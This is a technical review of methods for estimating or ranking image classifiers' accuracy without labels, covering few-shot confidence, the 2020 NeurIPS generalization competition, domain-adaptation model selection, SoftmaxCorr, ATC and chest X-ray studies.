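Even the confidence threshold makes many mistakes. If 30 of 100 new tasks were hard, it would flag 23 of them, along with 13 of the 70 easy ones. The evidence that the threshold transfers also comes from only one division of the classes. Ten classes allow only 252 combinations of five, so each combination appears about 40 times in each set of 10,000 tasks.

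### Confidence read as an accuracy

When Bontonou and colleagues used average confidence directly as their estimate of a task's accuracy, their average error was 2.40 points, about 40% less than the 4.14 points from always guessing the mean accuracy.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable chance variation. If each task had 150 unlabelled images, as in the threshold experiment, even a perfectly calibrated classifier with an average confidence of 85% could have an accuracy that differs from that confidence by up to 2.3 points on average. The logistic regression may therefore have been quite well calibrated on these tasks.

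This calibration probably depends on how long the classifier trains, because longer training can increase the scores, and therefore the confidence, without changing the predictions. Training for 500 epochs instead of 50 could raise the estimated accuracy without making the classifier more accurate. The new classes were also ImageNet photographs, like the ones the feature extractor had learned from, so X-rays would be a much harder test.

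Confidence can also help a developer decide which images to label next. In 5,000 tasks with one labelled example per class, the researchers added labels either at random or to the images with the lowest confidence. Random selection was better when they added only a few labels, because it spread them more evenly over the classes. With more labels, choosing the least confident images gave clearly higher accuracy, partly because this removed difficult images from the set left to classify.

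### Simulating the missing test set

Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, replace the missing test images with simulated feature vectors. They assume that each class's feature vectors follow a multivariate bell curve. For two equally common classes with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and centres a distance $r$ apart, the error of a nearest-mean classifier that knows the centres is

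$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The error is 16% if the centres are two standard deviations apart, and 2.3% if they are four apart.

With more than two classes there is usually no simple formula, so they fit a bell curve to each class's labelled examples, draw many artificial examples from the curves, and count how many the classifier gets wrong. For small samples they use a single $\sigma$ for all classes and directions, because a more detailed model would overfit. With five classes, they switch to a separate, unrestricted shape for each class only with more than 16 examples per class.

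The distance $r$ needs a correction. The average of a few examples is not exactly at the true centre of the class, and these random errors make the centres look further apart than they are. If $\hat{r}$ is the distance between the averages of $k$ examples per class, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{r}^2] = r^2 + \frac{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b)}{k},$$

where $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b)$ is the total variance of both classes, added up over all the features.

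This effect can be large. Suppose there are 512 features, each with a variance of 1, and the true centres are 2 apart. With five examples per class, the expected squared distance between the estimated centres is 4 + 1,024/5, or about 209, so they appear to be more than 14 apart. The formula would then predict an error of almost zero instead of 16%. Bendou and colleagues subtract the expected excess before simulating, and their method did poorly without this step. Other separation scores computed from a few labelled examples have the same problem, since they also depend on distances between class centres.

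They tested the method on 1,000 five-class tasks from each of several datasets. It predicted accuracy better than the Davies-Bouldin index on all of them, and better than leave-one-out cross-validation when there were few labelled examples. (Leave-one-out removes one example, trains on the rest, tests on the removed example, and repeats this for the others.)

To turn the Davies-Bouldin index into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line on other classes with known labels. The predictions were very poor when they fitted the line on ImageNet photographs and the new task involved flower species. In the threshold experiment, the relation between the index and accuracy also changed, even between two sets of ImageNet classes. The statistical model doesn't need a fitted line, but it was also less accurate on flowers than on classes similar to the training classes. It assumes that the features suit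 the new classes well enough for each class to form a single bell curve.

### Cross-validation with 25 examples

Leave-one-out may be a weak baseline. Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested four ways of estimating accuracy from the labelled examples alone, using five few-shot methods on three image collections. Each task again had five classes with five examples each. Five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the examples in turn after training on the rest, gave the estimates with the lowest average error in all 15 combinations of method and collection.

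Its errors were still large, between 4.7 and 14 points. For logistic regression on mini-ImageNet, the average error was 13.0 points with five-fold cross-validation, 17.9 with leave-one-out and 19.1 with a single held-out set. For prototypical networks, which classify an image by the nearest class mean, it was 9.0 with five-fold cross-validation and 16.1 with leave-one-out. Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that every method they tried had at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10 points.

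There may not be much room for improvement with so few labels. Even with 25 fresh test labels, estimating an accuracy of 60% would give an average error of about 8 points. The 2.40-point error for confidence is much lower, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the confidence estimate also used the unlabelled images and a stronger feature extractor.

Leave-one-out does badly because removing a test example from a balanced set leaves its class with four training examples while the others have five. The classifier is then a little less likely to predict that class, which is always the correct answer. On one dataset, leave-one-out estimated an accuracy of 16.8% for MAML, a method that learns starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly. The true accuracy was 69.5%, and random guessing would have scored 20%.

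Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that better estimators could use information from earlier tasks or other sources. The experiments with thresholds and straight lines show that this is risky, because what a developer learns from earlier classes may not apply to new ones.

### Few-shot tasks with vision-language models

Vision-language models have changed few-shot classification because they can classify images from the class names alone. The labelled examples are then used to improve a classifier that already works. But there is still usually no validation set, and training for too long can make the model worse.

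Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, fine-tuned CLIP, a vision-language model, on 16 labelled images from each ImageNet class. Accuracy on the training images kept rising, so the version with the highest training accuracy was the last one. Versions from the third to seventh epochs were more accurate than the last one on new images, especially on sketches and other images unlike the training data.

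They also collected images from a large public dataset by searching for the class names. Accuracy on these images fell throughout fine-tuning, because they differed from the training images. Using them as an ordinary validation set would therefore have meant not fine-tuning the model at all.

Their solution combines the two accuracies. For each saved version, let $g$ be its training accuracy minus the lowest training accuracy of any version, and let $h$ be the same difference for the collected images. The score is the harmonic mean,

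$$\frac{2gh}{g+h}.$$

Suppose training accuracy rises from 70% to 95% while accuracy on the collected images falls from 60% to 50%. The first version has $g = 0$ and the last has $h = 0$, so both score zero. A version in between, with accuracies of 85% and 57%, has $g = 15$ and $h = 7$ and scores 9.5.

In the experiment, Wang and colleagues used this score to select the version from the third epoch. They also used it to decide how many of the model's layers to fine-tune. They chose the top four, which gave an accuracy of 73.35% on ordinary ImageNet test images. The best possible choice gave 73.41%, and fine-tuning all the layers gave 72.32%. The score helps to choose a version but doesn't estimate its accuracy.

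Frozen feature extractors with simple classifiers are still in use. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, from November 2026, applies them to eleven image datasets with one to 16 labelled examples per class. It chooses its settings without ImageNet, because the ImageNet validation images also serve as the test set. Most of the methods it compares against have settings tuned separately for each dataset or on small validation sets, which generally gives them an advantage.

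## Can a proxy pick the better model?

The few-shot experiments kept the feature extractor fixed and varied the task. A developer choosing between classifiers instead compares different networks on the same data. The proxy has to rank the most accurate network first, but it doesn't have to estimate any network's accuracy.

### The 2020 competition

The problem is easier when the new images come from the same distribution as the training images. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition on this easier case. Entrants got trained networks and their training data, but no test images, and had to write a program that scored each network.

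*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) describes the 550 networks. They are grouped into eight tasks, each with 32 to 96 networks trained on the same images but with different settings, such as depth, batch size or dropout. Every network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, but test accuracy varied much more, ranging from 25% to 67% in one task.

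The organisers stopped training each network at a set loss, so entrants couldn't use training loss to compare the networks in a task. They also had no test images, so they couldn't measure confidence or cluster separation on new data. They had to find a measure based on how each network handled its training images.

### Conditional mutual information

Suppose the deeper networks in a task are more accurate. A proxy that only counts layers would then correlate with accuracy, but it would tell developers nothing they didn't know. The organisers used a score that gives no credit for this:

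1. Choose two settings, such as depth and batch size, and group the networks that have the same values of both.
2. For each pair of networks in a group, note which has the larger generalisation gap ($V_g$ is +1 or −1) and which has the larger proxy value ($V_c$ is +1 or −1).
3. Compute the mutual information $I$, which is how much $V_c$ tells you about $V_g$ within the groups, and divide it by its largest possible value, the entropy $H$ of $V_g$.
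4. Repeat this for every choice of two settings $S$, and keep the lowest result.

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \min_{S}\,\frac{I(V_c; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}$$

The layer-counting proxy scores zero, because it has the same value for all networks of the same depth.

The scores look low until you convert them into something more familiar. If a proxy puts a share $a$ of the pairs in the right order in every group, the result is

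$$100 \times \bigl(1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)\bigr).$$

A score of 9 then means about 68% of pairs are in the right order, a score of 23 means about 77%, and a score of 44 means about 87%. These shares are for the least favourable choice of settings, so the proxy may do better overall. A proxy that gets 87% of pairs in the wrong order also scores 44, because mutual information does not reflect the direction of a relationship.

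### The winning entry

The winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), described their entries in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their best entry multiplied two numbers, both computed from training images and their labels.

The first measure was a Davies-Bouldin index with the true classes as groups. Natekar and Sharma wanted a ratio because distances between feature vectors aren't comparable across networks of different shapes. They also averaged over all the other classes instead of taking only the worst pair, and averaging worked better on most tasks.

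The second was the error on blended images. They averaged two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and checked whether the network still predicted that class. With X-rays, this would mean blending two pneumonia images and counting how often the network no longer predicts pneumonia. A network that has memorised its examples one by one may well be wrong about points in between. (Mouton describes this factor as accuracy, but Natekar and Sharma's formula counts errors. That makes more sense, since a low Davies-Bouldin index is also the good direction.)

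The product did much better on some tasks than on others. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it scored 32.05, compared with 7.98 for the index alone and 22.75 for the blends alone. On CIFAR-10, the product and the blends alone both scored 0.00, and the index alone scored 1.76.

The index's performance depends heavily on the layer used. Natekar and Sharma used the first layer by default because the networks had different designs. When they switched to the third layer from the end, the index's score rose from 1.76 to 25.22 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.98 to 22.19 on SVHN. They suspected that clusters in the last layer before the output could be tight whether or not a network generalises, which fits later findings on neural collapse. They consider this kind of tailoring realistic, but they knew how well each layer scored on these two tasks, and a developer without test labels would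 not have that information.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Other entries used margins. Earlier, the margin was the true class's score minus another class's score. Here it is a distance, namely how far an image has to move before the predicted class changes. Finding the exact distance is impractical for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the scores of the predicted class and another class, then

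$$d \approx \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \rVert}.$$

The denominator is how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is 2 and can shrink by 4 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 0.5 away. Doubling all the network's scores doubles both the numerator and the denominator and leaves the distance unchanged, so margins avoid the scale problem that affects training loss.

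Researchers can measure this distance between images or between feature vectors at an inner layer. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) compared the two on the competition's networks. Distances between images had an average Kendall's $\tau$ with test accuracy of only 0.24, and the correlation was negative on two of the eight tasks. The average was 0.51 for distances at the first inner layer.

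Their explanation is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images never vary. The border pixels of MNIST digits are always black, for example, so it hardly matters if a network changes its prediction when they turn grey. Mouton and colleagues therefore allowed an image to move only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. This raised the average $\tau$ from 0.24 to 0.66.

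The table gives competition scores for the winning entry, for Natekar and Sharma's margins on blended images, and for these constrained margins. The competition used the first four tasks for development and the last four to determine the winner.

| Task | Test accuracy (%) | Winning entry | Margins on blends | Constrained margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67–86 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 39.37 |
| SVHN | 70–95 | 32.05 | 47.33 | 51.12 |
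| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 54–68 | 31.79 | 43.22 | 21.48 |
| CINIC-10, without | 25–67 | 15.92 | 34.57 | 5.12 |
| Flowers | 58–74 | 43.99 | 11.46 | 30.52 |
| Pets | 45–52 | 12.59 | 21.98 | 12.60 |
| FashionMNIST | 90–94 | 9.24 | 1.48 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 84–93 | 25.86 | 20.78 | 51.46 |
| Average, last four | | 22.92 | 13.93 | 27.03 |

Constrained margins have the highest average score on the final tasks, but each of the three columns has the best score on at least one of them. It also isn't obvious in advance which will work. Constrained margins did worst on the CINIC-10 task with the widest range of accuracies, where the models should be easiest to rank.

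On CIFAR-10, the relation between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six, so the margin is a poor way to choose between a shallow network and a deep one. All the networks tested were small by current standards, with 2 to 12 layers, and they classified tiny images.

### From development tasks to final tasks

Many entries did much worse on the final tasks. The runner-up tested how well networks classified altered training images, such as flipped or cropped ones. Mouton reports that its average score was 38.98 on the development tasks and 10.16 on the final ones. The score for Natekar and Sharma's method, which measured margins on blended images, fell from 31.56 to 13.93, and the score for a version that used altered images fell from 30.09 to 9.29.

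Mouton also reports that the winning solution lost 41%, but the table in the same thesis shows the winning measure improving from 19.94 to 22.92. The 41% probably comes from comparing two different entries. The figure of 22.92 is 41% below 38.9, the winners' best average on the two CINIC-10 tasks, which was for margins on blended images.

If so, the figure reflects that the proxy that looked best in development was not the best later, rather than one proxy getting worse. Natekar and Sharma could submit three entries and used them for three different measures. If they had submitted only the measure that looked best in development, they would have scored 13.93.

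Later results are harder to judge because the organisers released all the networks and their test accuracies. Mouton notes that several later papers don't keep the development and final tasks apart, so their methods may have been tuned on both. Mouton and colleagues say they did no tuning on the final tasks. One later method trains an image generator and measures accuracy on artificial test images. It averaged 50.93 on the development tasks, far above every other method, but it has no reported scores for flowers or pets because there were too few images to adapt the generator.

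### Choosing among adapted networks

A manufacturer can adapt a classifier to a new hospital by unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. Many methods exist, each has settings to tune, and training for too long can make the network worse. The manufacturer might end up with 2,000 saved versions and have no labels from the hospital to help it choose between them.

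Musgrave and colleagues, whose scores ClassSS and ClassAMI appeared earlier, tested this choice with ten adaptation methods on 31 pairs of source and target data. For each method they tried 100 random settings, and they saved 20 versions of the model from every run. Repeating most of this for a second feature layer brought the total to 1,000,000 saved versions. They computed 35 variants of eight scores for each version and compared them with its true target accuracy.

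Ordinary Spearman correlation is a misleading way to judge the scores. If a score ranks 100 versions of a classifier perfectly, except that the version with the highest score has an accuracy of zero, the Spearman correlation is still 0.94. A developer who picks the version with the highest score would then install a classifier that is always wrong.

Musgrave and colleagues therefore used a weighted Spearman correlation. If $r_i$ is version $i$'s rank by score and $q_i$ its rank by accuracy, with 1 the lowest, its weight is

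$$w_i = \max\left(\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}, \frac{q_i}{q_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

A version at the top of either ranking has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.25 for a version halfway up both rankings and to 0.01 for one a tenth of the way up both. The formula then computes a correlation of weighted ranks, so mistakes near the top affect the result most.

Two of their cases show the difference:

- In the Office-Home case described earlier, where ClassSS rated the least accurate versions highest, the ordinary correlation of 0.585 becomes a weighted correlation of 0.0.
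- For networks adapted from real photographs to art, low entropy (confident predictions) had an ordinary correlation of 0.845. But near the top, versions with accuracies anywhere from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy, and the weighted correlation is 0.247.

The weighting helps, but it's still a summary of the whole ranking. In the example with 100 versions, it only falls to 0.84.

### What worked on a million versions

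The table shows weighted correlations, averaged over all ten adaptation methods. Office-31, like Office-Home, contains images of everyday objects, and DomainNet contains clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. Soft neighbourhood density, in the last row, measures how many close neighbours each feature vector has.

| Score | Office-31 and Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source training images | 0.65 | 0.76 |
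| Accuracy on source validation images | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Low entropy, target images | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Nuclear norm, target images | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| ClassSS, target images | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| ClassAMI, target images | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| ClassAMI, source and target images | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | −0.84 | −0.93 |

The best score on the office collections is plain accuracy on the source validation set, which doesn't use the target images. It was also the best choice on average for six of the ten adaptation methods. The nuclear norm did better on DomainNet, where the shifts are larger.

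ClassAMI, which measures how well k-means clusters match the predicted labels, works well when the clusters include source images but is misleading without them. One possible reason is that adaptation can pull the target images into neat groups that no longer match the classes, and the predictions follow those groups. A network with this problem may also have damaged source clusters, which would lower the combined score.

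Soft neighbourhood density was the worst score everywhere. The versions with the highest scores were consistently among the least accurate. Some adaptation methods may have pushed the images towards the single cluster that wrongly gets a high score.

### What the choice costs

A developer cares less about correlation than about the accuracy of the version they deploy. For each adaptation method, Musgrave and colleagues used the score that worked best to pick five training runs and a version from each. They then compared the average accuracy of these versions with that of versions picked using target labels.

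The best combination was ClassAMI, computed on source and target images, with the adaptation method MCC. Its average accuracy was 68.6%, 2.3 points below selection with labels. The second and third best combinations also used ClassAMI. Across all ten methods, the gap ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

A few points of accuracy are often the entire benefit of adaptation. On DomainNet, source accuracy ranked most versions sensibly but put the unadapted network first. This is understandable, since adaptation gives up some source accuracy to gain target accuracy. For networks adapted from clip art to photographs by a method called DANN, selection with labels gave an accuracy of 53.8%, while selection by source accuracy gave 44.1%, the same as not adapting the network.

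The worst cases were on MNIST-M, which has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The starting network had an accuracy of 57.6%. DANN could raise this to 92.2%, but source accuracy again picked the starting network. ClassAMI did worse still with another method, where it picked versions with an average accuracy of 24.8% when 63.3% was available. (Musgrave and colleagues had matched scores to methods by their results on the other collections, and MNIST-M was an outlier in several ways.)

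### Why the highest score is often too high

These losses are larger than the correlations might suggest because picking the top-scoring version favors versions whose scores are wrongly high, as well as those that are accurate. The more versions there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the top score is partly due to error.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the proxy equal the true accuracy plus an independent error, with both following bell curves. The accuracies have mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the proxy's correlation with accuracy is $\rho$, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal numbers (2.51 for 100 numbers, 3.24 for 1,000). Then, on average,

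$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy of the best model} &= \bar{a} + \sigma m_N,\\
\text{accuracy of the chosen model} &= \bar{a} + \rho\,\sigma m_N,\\
\text{proxy value of the chosen model} &= \bar{a} + \sigma m_N/\rho.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the models' mean accuracy is 70%, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the correlation between the proxy and accuracy is 0.8. With 100 models, the best has an accuracy of 82.5%. The model chosen by the proxy has an accuracy of 80.0%, but the proxy estimates it at 85.7%. With 1,000 models, these figures are 86.2%, 83.0% and 90.3%. A larger pool therefore leads to a better choice, but the chosen model is further below the best one (3.2 points instead of 2.5), and the proxy overestimates its accuracy by more (7.3 points instead of 5.7).

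More unlabelled images from the hospital wouldn't fix this. They would reduce random error, but a network that is overconfident on dark X-rays will still be overconfident on another 5,000 of them.

In practice, large errors are often more common than a bell curve would predict, because the same fault can produce both a very high score and very low accuracy. For example, a network might label every image "normal" with full confidence. If even one of the 2,000 versions does this, it will have the highest average confidence and be selected.

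The problem should be greatest when training has directly optimised the score. One of the ten adaptation methods, BNM, trains the network to raise the nuclear norm of its predictions on target images. Training can raise the norm by making the predictions right or just by making them confident and varied, and a developer can't tell which happened from the norm alone. On DomainNet, the nuclear norm had a weighted correlation with accuracy of 0.67 among networks trained with BNM, and between 0.79 and 0.97 among networks trained with four other methods. ClassAMI, which BNM doesn't optimise, reached 0.90 among the BNM networks.

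The office collections fit this pattern less well. The nuclear norm's correlation was 0.43 for BNM networks and 0.92 for one other method, but only 0.38 for a third, which doesn't optimise the nuclear norm. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but the advice to choose models using a different score from the one used in training seems sound. Training loss is the extreme case, and it was uninformative in the 2020 competition.

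### SoftmaxCorr

A newer score tries to deal with the network that calls everything normal, and also with uneven classes. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, start from the prediction matrix $P$ for $M$ images and compute

$$C = \frac{P^\top P}{M}.$$

This is a table with one row and one column per class. If every prediction has a confidence of 1, the diagonal holds the predicted class shares and everything else is zero. Hesitation between two classes moves some of the total off the diagonal. SoftmaxCorr is the cosine similarity between $C$ and a reference table $R$, which has the expected class shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

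$$\text{SoftmaxCorr} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}R_{ij}}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert}$$

If a fully confident classifier puts 80% of X-rays in one class and 10% in each of the other two, its SoftmaxCorr score is 0.71 when the expected shares are equal and 1 when they are also 80%, 10% and 10%. Its nuclear norm score is 0.88 in both cases. Swapping the names of two equally common classes still doesn't change SoftmaxCorr, so, like the other label-free scores, it can't detect when a classifier has mixed up the two.

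Tu and colleagues estimate the expected shares by averaging the predictions of a large vision-language model that had no special training for the task. They also tried ranking the candidates by how often their predictions disagreed with that model's, but this was much less reliable, with correlations from −0.38 to 0.75 on six datasets.

SoftmaxCorr was tested on 173 ImageNet classifiers, 89 vision-language models, 65 CIFAR-10 networks, 45 networks for spotting tumours on slides, and a set of networks adapted to DomainNet. The table shows rank correlations with performance. "Weighted" is a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

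| Test | Source accuracy | Average confidence | ATC | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, six datasets, Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, six datasets, weighted | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, three datasets, Spearman | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Tumour slides, Spearman | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.42 |
| DomainNet, adapted networks, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

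SoftmaxCorr is the most consistent of the four. Its advantage over ATC on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from the images with heavy noise, on which ATC also did far worse than the nuclear norm. On ImageNet, ATC scores slightly lower than SoftmaxCorr on ordinary correlation but slightly higher when the top models are given more weight, so it may be the better choice for picking a single model. Unlike SoftmaxCorr, ATC needs labelled source images.

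None of the scores was very useful on the tumour slides. Tu and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on features that happened to occur with tumours in the training hospitals. This result is discouraging because the slides are the closest case in their study to the X-ray problem. The vision-language model also estimates class shares less accurately for medical images than for household objects, though a hospital might have records to use instead.

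Correlations may well be lower on other collections too, since ATC averaged 0.94 on ImageNet here but 0.68 in ODP-Bench.

### Labelling the disagreements

With correlations like these, a proxy is better for ruling out bad models than for choosing between good ones. The developer can then choose among the remaining models by labeling a few images on which their predictions differ.

Suppose two X-ray classifiers are left, and they disagree on 400 of the hospital's 5,000 images. A radiologist labels a random 100 of these. The first classifier is right on 55 of them, the second on 30, and neither on the other 15. The first is therefore about 2 percentage points more accurate across all 5,000 images, with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the radiologist had instead labelled a random 100 of the 5,000, the classifiers would have disagreed on only about eight, and the standard error would have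 been 2.6 points.

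## How large are the errors when the new data differ from the training data?

A hospital may need to know whether its classifier is right 90% or 70% of the time, which can't be determined from a ranking of models, even a correct one. In 2022 Garg and colleagues measured how far off several label-free accuracy estimates were, in percentage points. They trained classifiers on source data, estimated their accuracy on many target datasets, and then checked the estimates using the target labels. Most of the classifiers were standard image networks. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model.

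They tested four kinds of shift:

- **Artificial corruptions:** images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with added noise, blur, fog and so on, at five levels of severity.
- **Newly collected images:** repeat versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, sketches and artistic renditions, and digits from collections other than MNIST.
- **Shifts found in the field:** satellite images from later years, microscope images from other laboratory batches, product reviews by other customers, and online comments that mention particular demographic groups.
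- **New subpopulations:** four datasets called BREEDS, which merge ImageNet classes into broader ones. A classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others.

The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over four datasets per row. Arrows show the change after temperature scaling on source data. This scaling doesn't affect disagreement between two networks. ATC is average thresholded confidence, here using the largest class probability.

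| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruptions | 24.3 → 11.7 | 16.8 → 10.4 | 7.0 | 4.9 → 3.7 |
| Newly collected images | 17.8 → 9.1 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 10.1 | 4.1 → 2.4 |
| Shifts found in the field | 16.6 → 7.8 | 6.9 → 5.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 → 4.0 |
| BREEDS, familiar subpopulations | 24.6 → 12.9 | 18.8 → 12.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 → 6.5 |
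| BREEDS, new subpopulations | 39.9 → 26.0 | 34.0 → 25.4 | 24.2 | 17.3 → 14.8 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row. Temperature scaling roughly halves the error of average confidence in most rows, but leaves it well above ATC's. The results can also vary between training runs and network designs. On the satellite images, average confidence after temperature scaling was off by 12.8 points, with a standard deviation of 12.1 across four runs. With another network design, it was off by 5.0 points.

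Disagreement between two networks estimated accuracy reasonably well on corrupted ImageNet images, but was off by 17.9 points on the product reviews, where average confidence was off by 2.4 points. The two networks may often have made the same mistakes on the reviews.

ATC does worst on new subpopulations. Its largest error was 20.1 points, on Nonliving-26, a BREEDS dataset of objects. Using negative entropy instead of the largest probability lowers the average error for new subpopulations from 14.8 to 11.7 points, which is still large. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, labeling about five random test examples would give an estimate with an average error of 14.8 points. Matching the 2.4-point error on newly collected images would take almost 180 labels.

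ATC was already off by 6.5 points on familiar subpopulations, so new ones don't explain all of its error. Garg and colleagues trained the BREEDS networks from scratch, while their ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights. Still, the error more than doubled on new subpopulations. A network that has never seen a spaniel may confidently call it a cat, and a validation set without spaniels can't be used to measure how often this happens.

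### Why corrupted images can flatter a proxy

Researchers often use artificial corruptions because they can turn one labelled dataset into dozens of shifted ones. In the ImageNet tests, 95 of the 99 target sets were corrupted copies. Accuracy and confidence usually both fall as noise increases, so many scores will appear to track accuracy.

Suppose a developer blurs X-rays by three increasing amounts. The classifier's average confidence is 95%, 85% and 75%, and its accuracy is 90%, 70% and 50%. The line accuracy = 2 × confidence − 100 fits all three pairs exactly. At a new hospital, the images are sharp, but many patients have a disease that the classifier has rarely seen. If its average confidence there is 90%, the line predicts 80% accuracy. If its actual accuracy is 55%, the prediction is 25 percentage points too high.

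*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) compared nine scores on corrupted images and natural shifts. The table shows the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit between some of these scores and accuracy, averaged over three network designs. Office-31 and Office-Home are the two collections of everyday objects.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Office-31 | Office-Home |
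|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| ATC | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Disagreement | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Distance from training data | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Dispersion Score (cluster separation) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Gradient score | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

All of the scores appear to track accuracy well on corrupted images, but some have almost no relation to accuracy on Office-31. The Office-31 figures are rough because there are only six results per network design, obtained by training on each of the collection's three groups of images and testing on the other two. Those results also come from three separately trained classifiers, so they mix differences between classifiers with differences between datasets.

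The last row is the method Xie and colleagues propose. It gives each target image a temporary label, which is the predicted class if confidence exceeds 0.5 and a random class otherwise. It then calculates how much one training step on these labels would change the output layer. A large change suggests low accuracy.

They also tested thresholds other than 0.5. On corrupted CIFAR-10, every threshold from 0 to 0.9 gave an $R^2$ between 0.96 and 0.97, but on Office-31 the $R^2$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.69. A developer who tuned the method only on corrupted images would think that the threshold hardly mattered.

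### Learning accuracy from altered copies

The straight line that Deng and Zheng fitted to altered copies of labelled images has the same weakness. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy, whose inputs included the average feature vector and a summary of how the features vary together, as well as the distance between each copy and the training data.

Both methods were tested on five real datasets. The digit classifier was trained on MNIST and the object classifier on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Confidence above 0.7" is the share of images for which the classifier's confidence exceeds that fixed threshold.

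| Dataset | True accuracy | Confidence above 0.7 | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 10.1 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4 | 93.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Mean absolute error | | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

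The neural network's average error is less than a third of the straight line's. Caltech's plain backgrounds made the straight line's estimate inaccurate, but the network could use how the features differed as well as how far they had moved. The fixed threshold did best on the object photographs but poorly on the digits. Raising it to 0.9 lowered the accuracy estimate for Pascal to 78.6%.

Five datasets is a small sample, and the neural network needs far more altered copies to learn from than the line does. Deng and Zheng's method also assumes that their alterations approximate the real shift. They note that if the new images belonged to entirely different classes, the method would still return an accuracy estimate, which would clearly be wrong.

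Garg and colleagues tested whether a line fitted on one kind of shift carries over to another. They used the same idea as Deng and Zheng, but with the difference of confidences in place of the distance. They fitted the line on corrupted and newly collected images from familiar BREEDS subpopulations, then applied it to new subpopulations.

| BREEDS dataset | Difference of confidences | With fitted line | ATC, no line |
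|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

Fitting the line roughly halved the error, so what the developer learns from one shift is partly useful for another. But the remaining error averaged 13 points, and ATC, which used no labelled shifted images, did better on three of the four datasets.

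### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) studied a close counterpart of the hospital problem in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They used three public collections, CheXpertPlus, PadChest and NIH ChestX-Ray8, with about 496,000 chest X-rays in total. On each collection they trained separate classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then estimated each classifier's performance on unseen images from its own collection and from the other two.

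Within the same collection, the accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 points on average. On the other collections, they were off by 5 points, about as much as an estimate made by labeling 40 randomly chosen examples. All the methods were less accurate there, including average confidence, the difference of confidences and ATC.

A classifier can have high accuracy and still miss many ill patients, so Flühmann and colleagues also estimated measures such as recall and positive predictive value (PPV). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags, and PPV is the share of flagged patients who are ill.

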